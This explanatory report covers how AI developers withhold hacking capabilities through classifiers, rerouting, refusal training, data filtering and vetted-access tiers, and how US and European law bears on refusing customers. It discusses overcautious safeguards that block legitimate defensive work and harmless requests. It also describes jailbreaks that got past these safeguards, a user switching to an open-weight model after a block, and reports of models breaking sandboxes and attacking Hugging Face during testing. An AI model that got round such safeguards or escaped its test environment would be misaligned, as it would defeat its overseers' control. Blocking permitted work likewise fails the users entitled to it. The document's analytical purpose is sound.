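# AI Developers' Discretion to Withhold Capabilities from Customers, Including Offensive Cybersecurity

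## What does it mean for an AI developer to withhold a capability?

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), that train AI models and sell access to them. A model's capabilities are the things it can do when nothing blocks it, and developers rarely sell every capability to every customer. Since early 2026, the main capability they have withheld is hacking, which involves finding flaws in computer systems and writing exploits, the code or procedures that use a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable customers are therefore using a model that can write exploits, but the safeguards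 mostly prevent it from writing exploits for them.

### How customers reach a model

Which capabilities a developer can withhold depends first on who has the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

Most people who use a model never get a copy of the file. They use a chat product such as ChatGPT, which runs on the developer's computers. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Companies can also go through a cloud reseller such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which offer Claude. In each case, every request passes through servers that the developer or its reseller runs, so the developer keeps control after the sale. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) lists what this control allows.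 The developer can check who its users are, give them different levels of access, monitor how they use the model, cap the number of requests and shut out people who break the rules. It can also take back a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

When a developer sells through resellers, its control over access to a capability depends on what the resellers' systems support. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for looser safeguards, requires customers who buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to link their cloud accounts to Anthropic's own verification portal. But Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's two ways of selling Claude, does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default, so only customers with a special data-retention arrangement can use the program there.

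Developers have less control over open-weight models, because users download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer sees none of their requests. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but users can retrain it to comply. A current example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and the others work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so the comparison calls for some caution. But the loss of control doesn't depend on those percentages, because even much better safeguards wouldn't change the copies people have already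 downloaded.

A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it only as long as the weights don't leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Four things a developer can withhold

Suppose a bank's security team learns that the software on one of its servers has a publicly known flaw. A patch exists, but installing it means taking a payment system offline for a night, and the team would first like to know whether anyone could use the flaw to break into that server. The direct way to find out is to try, so the team wants a working exploit.

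A developer may withhold a whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the primary reasons for the limited release. Withholding a whole model also withholds its harmless uses, so a bank outside the group could not ask Mythos Preview for an exploit or for help with a spreadsheet.

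A developer can also withhold one capability and release the rest of the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests in restricted categories. Flagged requests went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified of the switch. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The bank's programmers would have had Fable for nearly all their work and Opus 4.8 for the exploit.

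It is harder to say exactly which cybersecurity tasks are withheld. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". According to the program's help page, all users can review code for security, patch known issues and look for flaws in their own source code, but validating an exploit may trigger a block. On either description, the bank can expect more help with patching a flaw than with proving that it can be exploited. Developers can also sell the results of a capability while withholding the capability itself. Since August 2026, customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, have received findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5. They do not get access to the model itself, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

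A developer can also withhold a use by forbidding a purpose in its usage policy, the list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. In an early example that Shevlane describes, OpenAI allowed customers to use its GPT-3 models to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) quotes the Anthropic policy in force since 12 November 2026, whose cyber section does not prohibit security testing on systems that the customer owns or operates. The bank may therefore test its own server, but this provision would not cover using the same exploit against another bank's server. The classifiers can still stop a request that the policy allows, so a block does not by itself mean that the customer broke a rule. Someone who gets the exploit by tricking the classifier still breaks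 the contract.

Finally, the developer can withhold service from a particular customer, so two banks could send the same request for an exploit and only one receive it. Such decisions are routine in trusted-access schemes, which give vetted customers abilities that the general public does not get. Anthropic says it may turn down an applicant if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity, if the organisation's main business is not defensive work, or if a government might be able to compel access. It may also turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, to which it takes "a more cautious approach". It can narrow or withdraw access after granting it.

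In practice these restrictions overlap. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, a product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a project. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The classifiers blocked the capability even though the policy allowed the use, and to get past them the engineer would have had to become a vetted customer, which meant providing an identity document and waiting several business days. The engineer finished the job with GLM-5.3 on European servers instead. This is one person's angry account, and, as KIberblick points out, it omits which Claude model was involved. It doesn't show how often such blocks happen, but it does illustrate how little a block achieves when an open-weight model can do the same job.

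### Why hacking is the main case

Developers also restrict capabilities other than hacking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with most biology and chemistry requests rerouted to the weaker model. According to Shevlane, Google's image-recognition service would recognise only certain celebrities' faces, and only for customers Google approved. The bank's request shows why hacking is harder to handle than face recognition.

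Attackers and defenders take the same steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills: discovering a vulnerability, and developing an exploit for a vulnerability that is already known. An attacker needs both. A defender does too, because a scanner may report hundreds of possible flaws, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at producing exploits, so removing that skill would make the tool worse for defence. Speed also helps both sides. In a test reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An exploit produced that quickly could help a bank decide what to patch that night, or help a thief break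 in before the patch is installed.

A request rarely reveals the customer's intent. The bank's team would name the server software, its version and the flaw, and ask for code that exploits it. An attacker would send the same request, and either could claim to own the server. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the same queries are beneficial from security professionals and dangerous from malicious actors. A classifier can recognise the topic of such a request fairly well but has much less evidence of its purpose, so the developer must either block honest customers along with malicious ones or find out who is asking.

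A developer might also try to build a model that programs well but hacks badly. Shevlane lists training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill as one option, but the evidence since then is discouraging. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that model scores on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking contests) rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025.

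The evidence for a jump in Mythos Preview's cyber ability is solid. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and put the model around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search. It is less certain that the jump came from general coding skill, since the claim that nobody trained for it comes from the company that trained the model. The link is plausible, though, because writing an exploit, like debugging, is largely a matter of reading code closely, guessing how it fails, running it and trying again. If the link holds, a developer that makes a model better at programming in order to sell it also makes it better at hacking, and has to separate the two abilities afterwards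 with safeguards around the model.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

AI developers were withholding capabilities before hacking became a concern. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and calls the decision an experiment. In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions so that people had time to study each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the withheld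 versions under agreements with OpenAI.

When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not see everything. Nobody could tell whether the delay had prevented misuse or there had been little to prevent. OpenAI was also losing the ability to withhold the model, because students at Brown University had already replicated it and published their version, partly to show that they could.

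Shevlane finds a deeper fault in OpenAI's method, which used size as a stand-in for danger. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including useful tasks, and no version could be recalled once it was public. Shevlane classes this as selective disclosure of information. He doubts that it can work for a dual-use technology, one that serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, because no amount of information lets users do only the good things. Microsoft researchers had already had this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless to users unless they found substitute code online, which gave them everything it could do.

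Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for the alternative, in which people can use the model as a tool, under controls, but don't receive the model file. It works like a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. OpenAI had already begun to work this way with GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about misuse. Structured access requires controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls that stop users from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. Fable and Mythos recognisably follow this approach, using classifiers and application forms to determine which capabilities users can access.

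Shevlane also raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not be accountable to anyone. Part of the reply is that publishing the weights would let each user do as they like with the model but give them no say over what others do with it, so the public would not gain the power that developers gave up. The rest of the reply is that developers need not decide alone. Governments could set standards for which capabilities a developer makes available, and to whom, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane was writing in 2022 about what might be possible. For a request like the bank's, the question now is which parts of the answer are up to the developer, and which are set by law, by the contract or by a government.

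## How do developers keep hacking abilities from some customers and sell them to others?

A developer can leave attack material out of a model's training data or train the model to refuse hacking requests, but those changes affect every customer who uses the model. To sell hacking abilities to some customers and not others, developers therefore rely mostly on checks outside the model. They can screen requests with classifiers, send flagged ones to a weaker model, verify customers' identities, or deal only with organisations they have picked.

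### Removing attack material from the training data

A developer can try to limit a model's hacking abilities by filtering material that teaches attacks out of its training text and code. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that removing this material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

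The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its gain over the older model. This is consistent with the link Carlini and colleagues reported between hacking and general coding skill, since filtering out attack material leaves general coding skill in place.

Every user gets the same weakened model, whether a hospital's security team or a thief. Moonshot can't sell the missing skill to vetted customers unless it trains another version. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to restore the skill by training the model on attack material. Much of this material is public because security researchers publish exploits for flaws that vendors have already fixed. Restoring the skill probably takes more work than getting around a refusal, because the user has to supply the missing knowledge.

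Moonshot had few other options, because classifiers, rerouting and account checks all depend on the developer's servers. It could publish a classifier with the weights, but users could leave it switched off, just as they can train away refusals. An open-weight developer that wants a restriction to last has to change the knowledge stored in the model or keep its most capable version on its own servers.

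### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training works best when the wording of a request reveals a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trained the model to refuse. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" is harder to judge, because the code may not belong to the person asking.

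OpenAI has since trained a model to refuse more cyber requests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Astra, which OpenAI was about to release in September, refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with the other 8.5%, and a user can reword a refused request and try again. Stricter training can also hinder defenders, because Astra may mistake a request to find and patch a flaw for an attack.

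The developer can reverse the training when it wants to sell the ability. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted customers, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the model could do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes it as "primarily trained to be more permissive", and the company did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

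By August, selected customers were also getting a more skilled model. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6-Cyber performed some hacking tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI made it from. To sell a separate model, a developer has to train it, test it and run it alongside the public one. The developer also has to guard against theft of a second set of weights, which has fewer refusals built in.

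### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos mainly with classifiers. The classifiers check both the user's requests and the model's outputs, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The difficult choice is which requests to block. Anthropic's classifiers allow clearly safe requests and block clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as finding security vulnerabilities, which a defender might well need to do. Finally, they block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

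The margin catches some dangerous requests that look safer than they are. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. If a jailbreak only slightly widens what the classifier lets through, the user gains only harmless answers from the margin. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat this design.

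In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report prompted a US export-control order, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the government lifted it. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work from inside the margin. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that produces only what a weaker model would produce without one.

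Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic reported that before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding faults, without finding a universal jailbreak. An external partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But single requests are an easy case for a classifier, and a serious attacker can spread the work over many messages. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief pre-launch testing.

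To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days. Business customers had to accept this even when they bought the models through another company. The classifiers therefore come with less privacy, even for customers who never ask about hacking.

Anthropic has since made the classifiers less intrusive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits remain blocked. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks alone doesn't confirm this, because blocks would also fall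 if the company had let more risky requests through.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

Fable 5.2 reroutes flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did, but it now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Customers may not get what they want from the weaker Opus 4.8 either, because it has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic used to loosen these only for members of its Cyber Verification Program. Rerouting helps most with harmless or only mildly risky requests, where a weaker model's answer is much better than none.

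OpenAI used the same method earlier in the year. Its *Cyber Safety* explains that the company rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. OpenAI first applied these checks to whole accounts, so a customer whose work looked suspicious could lose the better model until they joined Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for verified users. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would let a programmer who does an hour of security work a week keep the better model for other work.

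Rerouting makes little difference to customers who rarely ask about restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The developer also has to keep an older model running to handle the rerouted requests.

Rerouting can also protect the developer's business. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, and it also reroutes those requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's stated concern is that competitors in authoritarian countries would release similar abilities without safeguards, but rerouting also makes its product harder to copy.

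Rerouting happens on the developer's servers, so customers can't turn it off. They can try to trick the classifier or apply for an account on which the developer has made it less strict.

### OpenAI's tiers for verified customers

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks who is asking as well as what they ask. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

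In April OpenAI added more tiers and said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers, starting with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that access might be more limited for customers with zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their requests, and for those using the model through other companies' platforms. In both cases OpenAI would know less about who was using the model and why.

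In May OpenAI published examples of how its models respond at each level of access. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React Server Components, which programmers use to build websites. With ordinary GPT-5.5, the user gets a warning about possible cybersecurity risk, or a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks whether their software version is affected. For a customer with Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

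In the next request, the user asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help the user check systems they own. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live target and tests it on the practice server. The user provides no evidence in the request of having permission to attack the website. OpenAI relies on monitoring, its earlier vetting of the customer, and the customer's promise to stay within authorised limits.

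OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August under the name Daybreak, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often been refusing many defenders' requests. Blue did little for defenders with advanced needs. On an OpenAI benchmark of advanced cybersecurity requests, described by SiliconANGLE, the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests, Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red customers, completed 95%.

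Blue is still useful for more ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware, sorting reports of possible flaws and checking that a patch works. But OpenAI seems to have tightened access to exploit writing since May, when its lower level of Trusted Access was enough to get a working exploit for a published flaw. It now lists writing such exploits among the uses of Red. The bank from the earlier example, which wants an exploit to try on its own server, should therefore apply for Red.

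An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, and must verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device used to prove who is signing in. OpenAI disables password sign-in on these accounts. The precaution makes sense because a thief who took over an approved account would get the access without the vetting. Red is open only to approved businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest cyber model, also requires separate approval.

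Customers approved for Blue have to choose between a stronger model and looser safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on for particular people or projects. Customers may not resell it or build it into products for outsiders.

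### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program once offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. It added Mythos 5.2 the following month. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but customers must complete paperwork and accept closer supervision to get the extra abilities.

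The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This tier may be enough for the bank if it only needs to validate the flaw.

If the bank wants the exploit itself, it probably needs Red Team Access, which covers exploit development and penetration testing. A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The bank would have to document its security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and give evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. It would also have to attest to background checks and company-controlled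 devices. At most 75 people could use the access. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews, so approval may come too late for a bank deciding whether to patch a payment system tonight.

Specialized Access is for risky tests on systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and caps access at 25 people. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. In all three tiers, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

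These checks make it harder for an anonymous criminal to get access, but they can't rule out a dishonest employee at an approved firm. Other controls partly address that risk. Anthropic keeps records of most customers' use, and if an organisation using its developer console exceeds the cap on users, all the organisation's workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also stop accepting API keys, the codes that let software connect to an account. A stolen key could otherwise give an outsider the vetted customer's full access.

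Cloud companies that resell the models handle the technical side of these restrictions, but the developer decides which customers qualify. On Google's platform for AI agents, a customer approved by Anthropic must also accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Access to Mythos through cloud providers begins about five business days after approval. Amazon's Bedrock service lists OpenAI's Blue and Red models under separate names.

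### Choosing named organisations

The strictest way to restrict a hosted model is to give it only to organisations the developer has chosen. About 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports about 50 initial partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

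A short list is easier to supervise than a scheme with thousands of members, but it denies access to everyone else, however honest they are. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June relieved some of this pressure, because the public could now buy most of the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 went first to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Other organisations had no systematic way to apply for Mythos until the October expansion.

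OpenAI's policy was more open at first. When it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But in September OpenAI gave full use of Astra's hacking abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for critical infrastructure. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other customers were to get the model without its most advanced cyber abilities.

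OpenAI had reason to be more careful with Astra. It was the first model OpenAI planned to release that had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, meaning that under the right conditions it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one internal test, it found two such flaws and used them in an attack. The release also followed a July incident in which other OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

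OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's cyber abilities through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards, but so far it has extended those abilities only to Red. Anthropic has moved from a closed list to tiers that customers can apply for. The two companies started with quite different policies but now run similar systems. Both offer the public a restricted model, loosen safeguards for verified defenders, and reserve the most dangerous work for a few organisations.

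### Selling the results without the model

Customers who don't qualify for direct access to a model may still be able to buy products that use it. Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harmful tasks. A product that returns only patches or security alerts gives users much less opportunity to do that. Claude Security already works this way, and Anthropic has been helping security companies build Mythos into their own products.

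Anthropic's rules for these companies depend on how much control the end customer gets. A security firm may apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if its staff review the results and the client never sees the model's raw output. It may also apply to sell a defensive product that uses the model for a fixed task. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

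OpenAI has a similar programme. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and NCC Group, which can use Blue or Red in their work for clients. The clients get no access to the underlying model. The bank could hire one of these firms to test its server and find out whether the flaw is exploitable. Only the firm would need OpenAI's approval, but the bank would have to pay the firm and let outsiders test a payment system.

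### Who can get what, as of December 2026

The main arrangements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot are as follows.

| Developer and offer | Method | Who qualifies | What is unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard models | Refusal training and classifiers | General customers | Secure coding, code review and patching, but no specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity checks and looser safeguards | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
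| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Stronger vetting and separate cyber models | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Exploit development and penetration testing with GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | Classifiers and rerouting | General customers | Most of the model's abilities, but not exploit writing, penetration testing or most biology research |
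| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity checks and looser safeguards | Approved individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 and other models for defensive work, including checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Evidence of security work and a cap of 75 users | Approved organisations | Exploit development and authorised penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Joint review with the US government and a cap of 25 users | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
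| Anthropic, Claude Security | Results without access to the model | Claude Enterprise customers | Findings and suggested patches from Mythos 5.2 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attack material removed from training data | Anyone who downloads the weights | Everything the model can still do, with no vetted version |

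## Does a company's general right to decline business cover AI capabilities?

In US law, a company's general right to decline business mostly covers AI capabilities. A private firm may choose what to sell and to whom unless a specific rule removes that choice, so a bank has no general right to demand an exploit that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to provide. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), a case about a soap maker that refused to supply shops that sold below its chosen prices, the Supreme Court stated that a trader in an "entirely private business" may use its own discretion about whom it deals with. The Court made an exception for firms trying to create or keep a monopoly, which fall under antitrust law.

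Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, accept that the general right to decline business currently covers AI, but they want Congress to change the rule for AI. One of their examples is Harvey, a legal start-up that uses OpenAI's models and has OpenAI's start-up fund as an investor. OpenAI has a reason to favor Harvey over competing start-ups, and they see nothing in current law to stop it.

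European law starts from a similar rule. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Pharmaceutical Society v Boots* (1953) that displaying goods with a price doesn't oblige a shop to sell them, because the customer makes the offer at the till and the shop may decline it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and in *Sky Österreich* (2013) the EU's Court of Justice read this to include choosing whom to do business with. But the court upheld a law that made Sky let other broadcasters show short extracts of football matches to which it held exclusive rights.

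A firm faces less legal risk in choosing what to sell than in choosing whom to sell to. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), a disability case, a US appeals court said that a camera shop can't refuse to sell cameras to disabled people but needn't stock cameras designed for them. Moonshot was choosing what to sell when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a developer that uses trusted access is choosing its customers, and most exceptions to the general right to decline business concern the choice of customers.

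### Are AI developers common carriers?

Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve everyone on fair terms. Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts have held innkeepers to a similar duty since at least the fourteenth century. A traveller turned away at night might have had nowhere safe to sleep.

A US appeals court set out the usual modern test for a common carrier in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. FCC* (1976). A business is a common carrier if a law makes it serve everyone without distinction, or if it holds itself out to the public as doing so. A business that decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms is not a common carrier.

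Trusted access clearly fails this test, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide on each application separately.

The public models are closer to common carriers, since almost anyone in a supported country who accepts the terms can buy Fable or use ChatGPT. But a common carrier need only provide the service it offers. In *Johnson v Midland Railway* (1849), an English court held that a railway didn't have to carry coal on a route where it had never offered to carry it. By the same reasoning, a duty to sell Fable to everyone would only cover Fable with its safeguards on, so the bank still couldn't use it to get an exploit.

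In a second 1976 case between the same parties, the appeals court added that customers of a telecoms carrier send messages of their own choosing. A language model also differs from a telephone line in this respect, because a customer of Claude chooses the request but the model writes the answer, which is what the bank wants to buy.

Congress could impose a duty to serve by statute, as it did on railways in 1887. Regulators would struggle to impose one without Congress. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classed broadband providers as common carriers, but in January 2025 an appeals court struck down the rules because it read the existing statute differently. That statute is even less likely to cover AI developers, since they don't carry customers' messages as broadband companies do.

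Some state courts limit a business's right to refuse customers more than the general rule does. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Uston v. Resorts International* (1982) that a casino couldn't ban a card counter on its own authority, because a business that opens its premises to the public may not exclude people unreasonably. The court acknowledged that most states had no such rule. An AI developer could probably satisfy New Jersey's rule, since finding out who wants an exploit is a reasonable precaution.

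### Vetting by nationality and ownership

Anti-discrimination law is the exception most likely to affect an AI developer, because vetting involves judging applicants partly by who they are. These laws forbid refusals only on particular grounds. A developer may reject a bank because its security team lacks experience, but not because the team's leader is Black.

The main federal law on private contracts is 42 U.S.C. § 1981, which dates from 1866 and gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts as white citizens. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the statute covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not on national origin alone. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it allows private firms to turn away non-citizens. The appeals court that covers California treated citizenship as a protected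 ground in *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), a case about hiring.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader. It covers business establishments of every kind, and its protected grounds include race, religion, ancestry, national origin, citizenship and immigration status. A customer who wins can get at least $4,000 for each violation. The act matters here because Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in California. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer sued an online payments company whose terms barred his line of work. California's Supreme Court held that he could sue without first signing up, so a developer's published eligibility rules may be enough to start a case. The court didn't decide whether the ban was lawful. It had earlier limited the act to the listed characteristics and similar personal ones, so a developer can probably still require professional experience.

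A rule limiting exploit-writing tools to US citizens would be legally risky in California unless federal law, such as an export control, required it. A developer can ask for a passport to confirm an applicant's identity, but it shouldn't use the nationality on the passport to decide whether to grant access. The text of Britain's Equality Act 2010 is stricter, because it defines race to include nationality.

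Anthropic's main restriction of this kind is based on ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions Anthropic doesn't support, such as China. Anthropic says it worries that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to build competing ones. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the policy as the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers because of foreign ownership, and says it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

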